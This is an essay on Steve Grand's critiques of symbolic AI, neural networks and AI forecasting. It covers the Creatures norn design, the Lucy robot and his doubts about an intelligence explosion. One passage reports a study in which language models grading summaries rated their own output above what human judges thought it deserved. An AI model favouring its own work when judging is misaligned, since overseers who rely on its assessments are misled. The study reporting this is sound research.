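# Steve Grand's criticisms of mainstream AI, symbolic AI and AI hype

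## Steve Grand, the AI he grew up with, and the design of Creatures (to 1996)

Steve Grand (born 1958) is a British programmer and robot builder. He designed Creatures, a 1996 computer game in which players raise small furry animals called norns, each with a simulated brain, body chemistry and genes. For more than twenty years he has also criticised the way most researchers practise artificial intelligence (AI). In his view, they began with a wrong picture of the mind, treating it first as a logic program and later as a neural network without a body. He thinks people who forecast superhuman machines are extrapolating from methods that cannot produce them. Many of his criticisms stem from things he built himself, starting with Creatures.

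### Background

Grand has little formal training in AI. *The self-taught star* (Times Higher Education, 1998) credits him with two A levels, the exams English pupils sit at about eighteen. He trained as a primary school teacher but gave it up. He told Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002) that he had been interested in how children's minds develop, and he figured that if he couldn't teach children to learn things, he might be able to teach computers. He writes in *About me* that he got his first computer in 1978. He went on to write educational software and then games, one of which was published in the United States by Maxis, the company behind SimCity. Maxis wanted to work with him again, and the idea he suggested eventually became Creatures. In a later column, Grand described himself as "blissfully unencumbered by any qualifications for the job" and recalled starting in 1992 on what he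 thought would be a nine-month project, but it took about five years.

On the website of his current project, Phantasia, Grand says he prefers to be called a "cyberneticist", though he admits that few people know what the word means. Cybernetics is the study of how machines and animals regulate themselves through feedback. In *Steve Grand*, a long interview, he told Nason (2007) that he thinks in feedback loops where other people think in words or pictures. He also said that he works best alone, and that he is grateful for other researchers' data but has no duty to pay attention to their theories.

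Grand tests an idea by building something with it: "If they work, I was right, and if they don't, I was wrong." This gives a bit too much weight to the successes, because a working machine shows only that its mechanism can produce the behaviour. An animal's brain may produce it in some other way.

### Symbolic AI and two alternatives

The AI of Grand's youth was mostly symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons over them with written rules. This approach dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. Two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that manipulating symbols was necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

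MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, is a good example. Under one of its rules, reproduced by the University of Texas, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it lives without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.6, that it is Bacteroides. The weight is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1. According to *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on MYCIN's design, this factor distinguishes such rules from strict logical implication. To identify an organism, MYCIN worked backwards from the rules that concluded what it was and tried to establish whether their conditions held. People wrote all the rules, and a person also looked through the microscope, judged that the organism was rod-shaped and entered that into the program.

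By the time Grand started on Creatures, researchers had two other approaches. One was the neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose behaviour comes from learning rather than written rules. Each unit combines the signals it receives and passes on a result, and the network learns by changing the strengths of the connections.

The other was artificial life, which studies life by building systems, often simulated, that behave like living things. Its practitioners look for emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of simple parts without being programmed into any of them. The standard example is Craig Reynolds's 1987 flocking simulation, which Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) call seminal in *Creatures*. Each simulated bird keeps a little distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays near them. A flock forms, though no line of the program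 describes one. In 1994 Karl Sims used simulated evolution to develop both the bodies and the neural networks of creatures in a three-dimensional world.

Grand complained that most of this work relied on one mechanism at a time. In *Creatures*, a journal article about the game, published the year after the technical report, Grand (1997) wrote that "There is no such thing as half an organism". He asked why people build neural networks that have no chemistry, or simulate genetics without a digestive system. He intended his norns to have all of these.

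### How a norn works

The technical report is the designers' own account. Grand had asked Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, to evaluate the game. According to Times Higher Education, Cliff was so impressed that he joined as a consultant. Anil Malhotra worked with Grand at Millennium Interactive, the game's developer. Players have since examined the game's genetics, and the figures in Zucconi's 2020 explainer mostly agree with the report's.

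A norn's brain has roughly 1,000 neurons (952 by Zucconi's count) and 5,000 connections. The neurons fall into nine groups, which the designers called lobes. The table lists eight of them. Its last three counts come from Grand and colleagues, and the others come from Zucconi. The ninth lobe handles verbs that the player types.

| Lobe | Cells | What a firing cell stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus source | 40 | A kind of object in view, such as food or a toy |
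| Noun | 40 | The player has typed the name of that kind of object |
| Attention | 40 | The kind of object the norn is attending to |
| Drive | 16 (13 in use) | A bodily or emotional state, such as hunger, pain or fear |
| General sense | 32 (20 in use) | An event or relation, such as "it is near me" |
| Perception | about 128 | A copy of a signal from the drive, verb, general sense or attention lobe |
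| Concept | 640 | A combination of one to four perceptions |
| Decision | 16 | An action, such as "push" or "walk west" |

A concept cell fires only when all its inputs fire. With 128 inputs there are about 11 million possible combinations of up to four, but a norn has only 640 of these cells. Grand therefore made the wiring temporary. Each connection strengthens with repeated reward and otherwise weakens. When its strength reaches zero, it detaches and attaches somewhere else, so over a norn's life the cells tend to end up on combinations that have mattered to it.

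Each decision cell adds up the signals that favour its action and subtracts the signals against it. The program then runs the script for the action whose cell has the highest total.

Alongside the brain runs a simplified chemistry. A chemical here is just an arbitrary number from 0 to 255 with a concentration attached, and the genes determine which chemicals react with which. Drives are chemicals too: the higher the concentration of the hunger chemical, the more pressing the hunger. Two kinds of reaction do most of the teaching:

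- drive raiser → drive + punishment
- drive reducer + drive → reward

Reward and punishment are chemicals. Reward strengthens connections that favour an action, and punishment strengthens connections that count against it. The player can reward a norn by stroking it or punish it by slapping it.

About 320 genes specify all this in the first norns. They code for structures such as lobes, reactions and receptors, and the designers avoided genes for outward traits like fearlessness. When two norns mate, the program splices the parents' genes, occasionally dropping, duplicating or mutating one.

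### A hungry norn eats

Suppose a norn has gone some time without food and comes across a carrot.

1. The concentration of its hunger chemical is high, so the hunger cell in the drive lobe fires.
2. The carrot is in its line of sight. The "food" cell fires and wins the competition for attention, and the norn fixes its gaze on the carrot. Whatever it does next, it does to the carrot.
3. One concept cell has connections from "hunger", "food" and "it is near me". All three are active, so this cell fires too.
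4. Its signal reaches the decision lobe, where "push" comes out with the highest total. Pushing food is how norns eat.
5. The connection from the concept cell to "push" has just carried a signal into a firing cell. This makes the connection sensitive to reward for a while, and the sensitivity then fades.
6. Eating produces a hunger reducer, which reacts with the hunger chemical. Hunger falls and reward appears.
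7. The reward strengthens the connection that is still sensitive. The next time the norn is hungry and near food, "push" gets a bigger vote.

Step 5 deals with the problem of delayed rewards in learning. Hunger falls only after the choice is over, so without some trace of which connections were responsible, the reward could not reach the right ones.

The chemistry also makes the reward from a meal depend on how hungry the norn is. If one unit of reducer and one unit of hunger make one unit of reward, a norn with two units of hunger gets at most two units of reward from a meal, even if the meal contains ten units of reducer. Norns therefore "learn to eat when hungry but not when full", as Grand and colleagues put it.

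Each connection has two weights. The short-term weight jumps after a single reward or punishment, then drifts back towards the long-term weight, which changes slowly and acts as a running average. One bad experience therefore discourages a norn from repeating an action immediately, but not necessarily for life.

Norns can also generalise a little. When a norn first meets a situation with features A, B, C and D, concept cells fire for any combinations it has met before, such as D alone or A, B and D together, and what it learned from them counts towards its decision. In the designers' example, a norn sees a big green thing with staring eyes for the first time, but it has already had bad results from kissing things with staring eyes and from hitting big green things.

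### What Grand concluded, and the carrot problem

Grand told Salon that he had programmed the rules for being a nerve cell, a chemical reaction and a gene, and that the creatures' behaviour emerged from a large network of these. He said that nothing in the program knows what it is to be a creature. Sharples (1998) said much the same in *Nine hours to live in Eden*, a review of the sequel, though he had already read a technical paper on the game.

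This seems right about how norns choose what to do and when. No line of code makes a hungry norn walk over to the carrot. But Grand has also written that none of the norns' behaviour "was programmed in", which goes too far, because the actions themselves are scripts. Zucconi also lists 19 "instincts" in the first norns. These are genes that release reward or punishment for particular combinations of situation and action while the norn sleeps. One of them is for eating food when hungry, so the designer gave the norn in the example a head start.

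Grand and colleagues also mention norns that seemed to cooperate over a ball, and "chase" scenes that looked like unrequited love, but they admit they could not tell how much of this was genuine and how much observers were reading into it. They called the brain model "primitively Behaviorist", offered no experimental results, and wrote that sales figures would be their results. The game had sold 600,000 copies by October 1998. They did not claim that norns were alive, but in 2000 Grand told *New Scientist* that he was "happy to call them alive", as quoted on Stanford University's *Creatures* page.

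The more serious limit is in step 2, because norns do not see. When a norn looks at a carrot, Grand told Nason in 2007, it gets a signal on its "food" neuron rather than a million coloured blobs of light that it must interpret as an object. He said that he "chose to cheat a lot" because Creatures was an entertainment product and had to work, and that bypassing perception avoids 99.9% of the problems. The 1996 report had already described the senses as "semi-symbolic", though his later wording is much franker.

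It also puts norns closer to MYCIN than Grand's account of them suggests. "Hungry, and food, and near, therefore push" is a weighted if-then rule. The two systems do differ in how they get their rules, since experts supplied MYCIN's, while a norn acquires its own through changing connections and rewards. But in both cases a person has already divided the world into categories, and the program starts from the labels. Creatures is decent evidence that simulated cells and chemicals can learn to choose between actions, but not that they could learn to recognise an object such as a carrot.

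### What others made of it

Nason's interview quotes Rodney Brooks, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, who wrote that Grand had shown academics how to do something they had been working on for years, "without the prevailing academic biases". In the same interview, the philosopher Daniel Dennett praised Grand for modelling about two levels deeper than most AI researchers would have advised, because the extra detail produced realistic side effects that justified it. That description fits the norns' chemistry but hardly fits their eyesight. Dennett was sympathetic to Grand and wrote a blurb for his book, as Grand mentions in *Phantasian Biology 101*. In these remarks, neither man takes a view on Grand's broader case against mainstream AI.

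Grand made that case over the following decades, mainly in these places:

- **2000–2001:** *Creation: Life and How to Make It*, his first book
- **January 2002:** the interview with Salon
- **2002:** "Machines Like Us", a keynote talk at the Applied Knowledge Research Institute's seminar
- **2004:** *Growing Up with Lucy*, his book about building a robot orangutan, the subject of Times Higher Education's *Man in the street sheds light on AI* (2004)
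- **August 2007:** the interview with Nason, for the website Machines Like Us
- **By February 2011:** his WordPress blog
- **2014:** a TEDx talk in Porto, "What is the Secret of Consciousness?"
- **Around late 2015:** an interview for How We Get To Next's *The Brain in the Machine*
- **From September 2024:** posts on the public Phantasia site

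## Against logic machines and simple neural networks (2000 to 2007)

After Creatures, Grand set out to explain why he thought AI research had stalled. In her 2001 review of *Creation* for the technology site Slashdot, Sue Wilcox wrote that by the end of the book readers find they have been "smooth talked into abandoning the last fifty years of AI research". In *Growing Up with Lucy*, Grand described the field as "stuck halfway up a dead end creek without a paddle", a line Wilcox quoted in her 2004 review of that book.

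### The "magic machine"

Grand gave a short version of the argument to Salon in January 2002. He said the people who started AI just after the war were used to command and control, so they assumed that the brain had a central controller. Many were mathematicians who thought perfectly logical thought was the highest kind, and they tried to build perfectly logical machines. Grand's counterexample was *Star Trek*, where Captain Kirk, who has emotions and common sense, keeps outdoing Mr Spock. AI's founders also took the digital computer to be the epitome of a brain, he said, and their problem became how to make a computer intelligent.

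A breakaway group decided that brains are nothing like computers and that the clever part must be the neuron. According to Grand, they thought they only had to "grow a few brain cells together in a bucket" for the result to become intelligent. Each camp believed it had found the "magic machine". Grand thought both were wrong but didn't claim to have found it himself.

Grand somewhat oversimplifies the logic camp, but people did hold the view he was attacking. The best-known version is Newell and Simon's claim about symbols and general intelligence, which they named the physical symbol system hypothesis in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores symbols, combines them into structures, and has processes for creating and changing those structures. They counted people as such systems too, and they had some evidence. Their Logic Theorist program of 1956 proved 38 of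 the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and when they asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles, the steps people described often resembled a program's search.

Grand's main argument against central control is that the controller would need too much information. In a passage from *Creation* quoted in *Acuitas Diary #90 (November 2025)*, he writes that "Top-down control leads to complexity explosions", because the controller's burden grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten parts that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have about a million. He preferred a hierarchy of feedback loops, each doing its own small job and using information only from the loops it interacts with directly.

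The diary is by a hobbyist AI developer who signs herself Jenny. She likes the feedback loops but doesn't accept the combinatorial explosion. She argues that a planning centre can leave the details to lower controllers and work from their summaries, and that people seem to have something like this in what psychologists call executive function. This is a good reply, because the exponential growth only matters if the controller has to tell every combination apart, and no manager does that. She also points out that combining enough small pieces does not guarantee that anything interesting will emerge.

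Much of this was familiar by 2002. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people act on a trained feel for the situation, and that rules cannot replace it because each rule would need further rules for when to apply it. From the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks built robots out of layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central model of the world. Brooks wanted his robots to do without internal models, but Grand came to think that the most important thing about a brain was its ability to simulate the world.

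Grand, Dreyfus and Brooks have been largely right about hand-written rules. Developers now train most AI systems on examples, and hardly anyone tries to write down the rules of English or what a cat looks like. Even if formal logic made a poor model of the whole mind, it works very well in proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. AI systems now use these programs to check their own mathematics. Newell and Simon's defenders could also argue that a neural network manipulates symbols when it writes out its reasoning in words.

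### Neurons in a bucket

However, the learned systems that displaced rule-based ones came from neural network research, which Grand also dismissed. His bucket metaphor was never fair to the field. By the late 1980s, neural network researchers were arguing mostly about how to arrange the units and adjust the connections.

His more specific objection was that they had picked the wrong building block. According to Kessels's *Summary* (2008), a reader's digest of *Growing Up with Lucy* with page numbers, Grand distinguishes four kinds of nervous system:

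- ad hoc networks of individual neurons, in very primitive animals
- repeated circuits of neurons that evolution can reconfigure, in insects
- arrays of neurons, or maps, that reconfigure themselves during the animal's life, in mammals
- maps between which the brain can switch information at will, in humans and other primates

If Grand is right, the mammalian cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is made of general-purpose blocks, each a variation on one design. Wilcox reports that Grand compared working out such a brain to taking apart a Lego house, and working out a simpler animal's brain to untangling Christmas tree lights. On this view, a worm might be harder to model than a person.

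Today's large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, fit this idea in one respect, because their layers are all built to the same plan. But they have nothing like the feedback loops Grand wanted inside each block, and their units are even simpler than a norn's neurons. Layout and training matter a great deal, so nobody has shown that a bucket of neurons becomes intelligent. Still, the neuron camp was much closer to something that works than Grand acknowledged.

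### The ringing bell

Grand also thought that both camps had a mistaken idea of computation. He told Nason in 2007 that when someone hits a bell, millions of vibrations interfere with one another, the ones that reinforce each other dominate almost at once, and the bell rings with its own note. No sequence of rules selects which vibrations to keep. He thought brains compute in this way, with everything acting in parallel and no list of instructions.

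Grand's criticism doesn't rule out intelligence in a digital computer. He called the computer "a fantastic device for pretending to be other kinds of machines", and he used one to simulate neurons and chemicals. He advised programmers to write the rules for the simulated parts, then stop thinking like programmers as early as possible and start arranging the parts like biologists.

The bell argument works well against systems like MYCIN but has little force against neural networks. In a trained network, signals pass through many connections at once and the strongest combination determines the output, without an if-then rule to select it. The underlying hardware carries out instructions, as Grand's own did.

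### Emotion, wanting and starting as a baby

Grand thought both camps had left out emotion. He told Salon that emotion modulates behaviour, so a person can walk forward angrily or cheerfully. It also provides "the value by which we measure things", without which a creature could not tell whether an action turned out well or badly and so could never learn from it. The norns' reward and punishment chemicals are a simple version of this.

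Almost any machine-learning researcher would agree that learning needs some measure of success. A language model in training is scored on how well it predicts the next piece of text, and in later training it may be rewarded when people like its answer or its code passes a test. These scores and rewards are value signals, so if emotion is just a value signal, language models have always had it.

Grand seems to have meant more than that. Throughout its life, a norn's own chemistry rewards it when its hunger falls. A language model's developers compute its reward from outside, and its connection strengths normally stay fixed after training. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* offers Grand some support. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals, and proposes that evolution gave the brain many highly specific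 ones, each training a different part of the cortex. If so, one overall score is a poor substitute for what fear, hunger and loneliness do in an animal. But this is an argument for better training signals, which engineers could supply without settling whether the machine feels anything.

In 2025 and 2026 researchers also found patterns of internal activity in language models that correspond to particular emotions. A model of human writing probably needs such patterns to predict what a frightened person will write next, so finding them shows little. If a pattern changes how the model behaves, it serves one of the two functions Grand gave to emotion. To serve the other, it would have to reflect how the model's own actions turned out and change what the model learns.

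Grand told Salon that a computer might be able to speak English, but that under most researchers' plans it would have nothing it wanted to say. Without that, he said, it was "just going to sit there". Fluent speech has turned out not to require a desire to talk, since language models hold long conversations and nobody gave them a need to do so. They do mostly sit there until someone types something. But once a person has set a goal, an AI agent can work on it for hours, so an instruction can replace a desire for many practical purposes.

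He also said that a truly intelligent machine would have to start as a baby, knowing nothing, and find out where its body ends and who its mother is. Even Einstein, he said, took five years to learn to tie his shoelaces. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult's. Language models begin with random connections and learn nearly everything, which supports Turing's suggestion and part of Grand's claim. But they learn in a very different order from a baby, taking in a vast amount of text without ever having handled an object.

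### Pocket calculators and the Chinese Room

When Nason asked what was wrong with the field, Grand said that it confused two projects. "Soft" AI automates tasks that people need intelligence to do. He thought this was laudable but didn't require an intelligent machine. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic without the intelligence he needs to do it. "Hard" AI is the attempt to make something that is itself intelligent, and he didn't believe anyone knew how to do that "beyond a trivial level".

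The calculator example shows that doing one clever task isn't enough, but it is less helpful for judging a system that does thousands of different tasks, including some its makers never thought of. Grand's distinction depends on what happens inside the machine, and in the interview he gave no test for telling the two kinds apart from the outside. Without such a test, anyone can classify each new success as soft AI, so the claim that hard AI has made no progress can't be refuted.

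These terms sound like the philosopher John Searle's "weak" and "strong" AI, but they divide things differently. For Searle, weak AI uses computers as tools for studying the mind, and strong AI is the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He attacked strong AI in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, and people outside pass in questions in Chinese. By matching the shapes of the symbols to the rules, he produces answers good enough to make them think he speaks Chinese, but he still understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, because it too only shuffles symbols by their shape.

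When Nason brought up Searle's view, Grand first called it "balderdash and poppycock". He then took that back and said Searle had had a very good point at the time, because classical AI tried to copy a mind's outward behaviour without regard to its structure, and so made something more like a portrait than a person. But Grand thought that simulated neurons could be conscious if physical ones could. He didn't think the Chinese Room applied to them, since the neurons in a Chinese speaker's head understand Chinese together even though no single neuron does.

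Searle had already answered both parts of this. Against the idea that the whole system understands, he argued that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle also said that a program simulating a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one would copy the pattern of firing but leave out whatever it is about real neurons that produces understanding. Grand would presumably say that nothing is left out, since he held that the arrangement matters rather than the material. The room doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it relies on people's intuition about a man with a book, and their intuition about billions of interacting parts may be unreliable.

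### Lucy: why a robot?

Lucy was Grand's attempt to build hard AI. He had decided that norns lacked imagination. They reacted to what was in front of them and couldn't think ahead, and he wanted to find out where that ability comes from. He told Salon he was aiming for something like a four-month-old baby, though Lucy had no brain at that point because he was still working on the theory. In her New York Times profile, *Man Who Would Be God*, Lyall (2002) quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins's view that "if anyone could pull off such a spectacular coup, it would be him".

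Grand gave Nason several reasons for building a physical robot. One, which he called shameful, was that he was fed up with people saying his simulated creatures weren't real. Lucy's neurons were as virtual as a norn's, and it amused him that nobody minded once she had a body. A better reason was that nobody can bluff the laws of physics. He had spared the norns the work of perception, but he couldn't do that for a robot that saw through a camera. The real world also supplies light, sound, gravity and friction, which the computers of the day couldn't simulate well enough in real time.

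Lucy was a robot modelled on the top half of an orangutan. According to Lacey's article *Robots*, in a Cambridge student science magazine, she had two ears, one working eye, sensors for touch and temperature, a voice, and a brain of more than 50,000 virtual neurons. Electric motors pulled her joints through springs, so that her arms would behave a little as if they had muscles.

### How the brain was meant to work

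Grand's central idea was that each map in the cortex acts as a servo, a control device that compares a desired state with the current one and acts to close the gap. A thermostat does this with temperature. He simplified the six layers of the cortex to four, as Kessels explains:

| Layer | Connection | Part in the servo |
|---|---|---|
| A | Input from higher maps | The desired state |
| B | Output to higher maps | A report on what is happening |
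| C | Input from the senses or lower maps | The current state |
| D | Output to muscles or lower maps | The action that closes the gap |

Because the layers fit together, maps can be chained. The signals coming down from higher maps amount to attention or anticipation in a chain that deals mainly with the senses, and to intention in one that deals mainly with movement.

Anticipation matters because nerves are slow. To keep its eyes on a flying bird, an animal has to aim them at where the bird will be by the time the muscles have moved. Grand thought that imagination grew out of this anticipation. A brain that has to simulate the next fraction of a second can also simulate events further ahead, or what would happen if things were different.

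Some neuroscientists had similar ideas, so Grand's scheme was less isolated than his remarks about other people's theories might suggest. Predictive coding theories propose that the brain keeps an internal model of the world, and perceives and learns by reducing the errors in its predictions. They draw on the fact that areas of the cortex that send signals forward also receive signals back. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard had published an influential version for vision in 1999.

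His other main idea was that perception and movement depend on coordinate transforms, which convert a position measured from one point of view into one measured from another. Suppose Lucy's eye is turned 20° to the right and a banana appears 5° to the left of the centre of its view. Relative to her head, the banana is 15° to the right. If her head is turned 10° to the left, the banana is 5° to the right of her body. To point at it, she must also convert its position into angles at the shoulder.

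Grand hoped that a series of such transforms could also solve what he called the central mystery of perception. The pattern a banana makes on the retina varies greatly with its distance and angle, yet people always see a banana. In the version that Kessels describes, one visual area, V1, centres the image of the object. The next, V2, draws the image towards the centre, and the number of points arriving there at each moment forms a "time signature". The points on a round apple's outline are all about equally far from the centre, so they arrive in one burst, while a banana's arrive over a longer period. Turning the banana changes none of the distances, so the signature stays the same.

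It's a neat idea and should be able to separate apples from bananas, but it discards direction, so a shape and its mirror image have identical signatures, as do many less similar shapes. Igor Aleksander, a professor of neural systems engineering, raised a different problem in his Times Higher Education review. Grand had placed a solid, integrated visual world in V1 and V2, whereas the work of Francis Crick and Christof Koch pointed to deeper regions, where motor areas can help compensate for movements of the eyes, head and body. Aleksander called his own objection nit-picking and liked the book very much.

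### What Lucy could do

Wilcox says that at the end of the book Lucy could grunt and, on a good day, point at a banana if asked. Grand similarly told Nason in 2007 that he had a robot that could recognise bananas "on a good day". He later rated her intelligence, in How We Get To Next, as roughly that of a frog.

Accounts differ on how much of this she learned. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *'Lucy' robot developed by Steve Grand, Somerset, England, 2001-2006*, is too generous in crediting her with learning to tell a banana from apples "without any programming or human help". Lacey explains that Grand used conventional programs to simulate several brain structures, including the superior colliculus, which links vision to movement. Lucy started with no knowledge of either fruit and had to work out the difference, but Grand built in her preference for bananas and admitted that she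 pointed at them because he had wired her to. He had told Salon before building her that machines need wants of their own, but Lucy had none that she had acquired herself.

Grand told Nason that a few lines of code can find something yellow in a picture, which made thousands of simulated neurons look like overkill. He also conceded that his methods "almost certainly don't match anything that's actually happening in the mammalian brain". Yet he had argued in the same interview that AI should start from the brain because it is the only generally intelligent machine anyone knows of. If Lucy's methods weren't the brain's, then her success with bananas is little evidence about brains, and her failures aren't evidence against copying them. Grand did feel he was starting to get a sense of the principles. Other researchers had little to check this against because, as Wilcox notes, he had released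 no code and published no technical papers on Lucy.

The comparison with other work of the time is unflattering to Grand. By 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and banks were using such networks to read cheques. These networks apply the same small learned filters across an image, which helps them recognise a shape wherever it appears. In 2012 a much larger network of this kind easily beat the established methods at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Their layered design owes something to research on the visual cortex, so Grand was partly right to send AI researchers to neuroscience, but the networks didn't need chemistry, emotions or arms to work.

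Lucy might have done better with more time. Grand lived on his savings until he received a grant from NESTA, a British body that funds science and the arts, and when that ran out he had to find paid work. The Creatures Wiki lists the project as on hold from 28 July 2005, "pending more funds", though the museum dates the robot to 2006. As Jenny observes in *Acuitas Diary #80 (January 2025)*, the project stopped before Grand could test his ideas about language and higher reasoning.

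## Against forecasts and fears of superhuman AI (2007 to 2015, and the record since)

Lucy was already on hold when Machines Like Us published Grand's interview on 27 August 2007. Near the end, Nason told him that several well-known futurists expected machines to reach human-level intelligence early in this century, and asked whether AI was, as they claimed, the last thing humanity need ever invent. Nason did not name the futurists, but Ray Kurzweil is a likely candidate, since his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI by 2029. The idea of a last invention goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965, in a passage quoted in YHouse's *Symbiotic AI* (2018), that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

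Grand replied that human-level AI some time soon was "very unlikely, but possible". He was much surer that the futurists' reasoning was worthless, whether or not they turned out to be right.

### Jumping to the moon

Grand thought it was a mistake to predict human-level AI by extrapolating from past progress. AI had barely started fifty years earlier and could now do several things that people use intelligence to do, so anyone extending the trend would expect human-level machines within a few decades. He compared this to someone who learns to jump twice as high this year as last year and concludes that they will soon reach the moon. Getting to the moon, he said, takes "a completely different method of propulsion".

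His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A trend in what a method achieves lasts only as long as the method has room to improve.
2. The methods of 2007 could not reach human-level intelligence, however much people improved them.
3. Faster computers would not help, because computing power was "not the limiting factor".
4. AI therefore needed a breakthrough, a completely new way of looking at the problem.
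5. Nobody can predict a breakthrough or say that they are 75% of the way to one.
6. So present trends say nothing about when human-level AI will arrive.

Step 1 is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because a forecaster doesn't always need to know what the next breakthrough will be. Propeller aircraft got faster for decades, then ran into trouble near the speed of sound. Someone who had extended the trend anyway would have done fairly well, because jet engines let aircraft keep getting faster. Kurzweil made the same point about computing, where the trend continued through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

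The argument depends mostly on step 2. Everyone knows that jumping won't work because a half-metre jump needs a take-off speed of about 3 metres per second, and escaping the Earth needs about 11,200. Grand had no such figures for how much AI required or how far the existing methods could go. Instead he complained that "We've been cheating by doing things the easy way", and he had used the same word earlier in the interview for the norns' ready-made eyesight. That is a decent reason to doubt that a chess program is on the way to becoming a mind, but it doesn't establish a limit on what existing methods can achieve. Hubert Dreyfus had the same difficulty decades earlier, when he compared AI's early successes to climbing a tree to get to the moon.

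By the reasoning in step 5, nobody can say that AI is 75% of the way to a breakthrough. The same reasoning rules out saying that it is only 5% of the way, so it is hard to see what supports "very unlikely". In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day or so.

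Grand's colleague Toby Simpson, the producer of Creatures, had been more hopeful. He told Times Higher Education in 1998 that "By the year 2020 we want to have human-level intelligence in a machine." There is no sign that Grand shared Simpson's target date.

### A rocket, or a better jump?

In 2012, five years after the interview, a large neural network won the image-classification contest, and large language models followed. Grand's argument seems to allow two descriptions of these developments.

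One possibility is that the breakthrough came. The best AI of 2007 consisted mostly of separate systems for separate jobs, whereas a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design in which each piece of a text can draw directly on every other piece, and nearly all of today's language models descend from it. If this was the breakthrough, Grand was right that the older systems wouldn't get there and that nobody could schedule their replacement, though it came sooner than he expected. But his 2007 argument would then not apply to current AI, and anyone claiming that language models won't get there either would need a new argument.

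The other description is that researchers got much better at jumping. Language models still learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986, and LeCun's digit readers used it in the 1990s. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, from 2019, but had almost the same design. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't do.

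I think most researchers would agree that this description fits the history of the technique better, and it is the more damaging one for Grand's argument. He said that the existing approach "simply won't work" and that computing power wasn't the problem. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared more than 200 results from models built between 2012 and 2023. They attributed roughly 60% to 95% of the improvement in predicting text to greater computing power and larger training runs, and the rest to better algorithms. The split is rough, partly because some ideas, including the transformer, help large models much more than small ones. Even so, step 3 looks wrong for neural networks. It was right about symbolic AI, because MYCIN would give the same advice on a modern chip, only faster.

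Some people who have worked on large models still think the models need something more. In *Jennifer Prendki explains why AI needs to emulate life* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Prendki, a quantum physicist by training, describes how that work convinced her that current AI needs inspiration from living organisms. Her view is close to Grand's 2007 prediction that the solutions would come from computational neuroscience. But she was speaking in July 2025, and a lot has happened since.

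### How the forecasts turned out

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which forecasters predicted how well AI would do on four benchmarks by June 2022. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On problems from school mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected the best model to score about 13%, and it scored 50%. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, a test of whether image classifiers can correctly label deliberately altered pictures.

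This is awkward for Grand, who complained that forecasters got carried away by trends, because these forecasters were mostly too cautious. But one contest is a small sample, and a score on a fixed set of problems cannot rule out a ceiling above that score.

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, are harder to dismiss, because the problems are new each year and nobody can train a model on the answers beforehand. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which is gold-medal standard.

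Grand could still classify this as "soft" AI, along with the pocket calculator. But he told Nason the futurists were wrong about what machines would be able to do, and that forecast has little value if he can defend it by reclassifying each achievement.

He would do better to point out that these tests are tidier than much ordinary work. An olympiad problem is fully stated and has a definite answer, but at work a person often has to decide what the problem is and notice when a first attempt isn't good enough. Language models have had trouble judging their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models grading summaries gave their own higher marks than human judges thought they deserved.

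Human-level AI as the futurists meant it, a machine that can do more or less whatever a person can, had not arrived by December 2026. Grand's prediction of "very unlikely" has therefore not been proved wrong outright, but his reasons for it have held up badly.

A test on ordinary office work could eventually support Grand's view. Suppose successive models were tested over several years, each trained with ten times the computing power of the last, and their scores on the office work hardly moved while their benchmark results kept rising. That would look very much like jumping. The evidence would be stronger still if a system modelled on the brain then did the work with a fraction of the computing power.

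### Would it "romp ahead"?

Grand also questioned the idea that human-level AI would be the last invention. He said he saw no reason to suppose that, "if and when" it came, it would "romp ahead of us and get rapidly smarter".

Grand was denying what is usually called the intelligence explosion, in which an AI good enough at AI research would design a better AI, which would be better at AI research too, and so on. Many people call the outcome the singularity, a word that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made popular with a 1993 essay. Grand didn't use the word in his answer. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits Vinge's argument into steps, beginning with the claim that people will build computers of at least human intelligence. That such computers would then rapidly improve themselves is a further claim, and a person can accept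 either one without the other.

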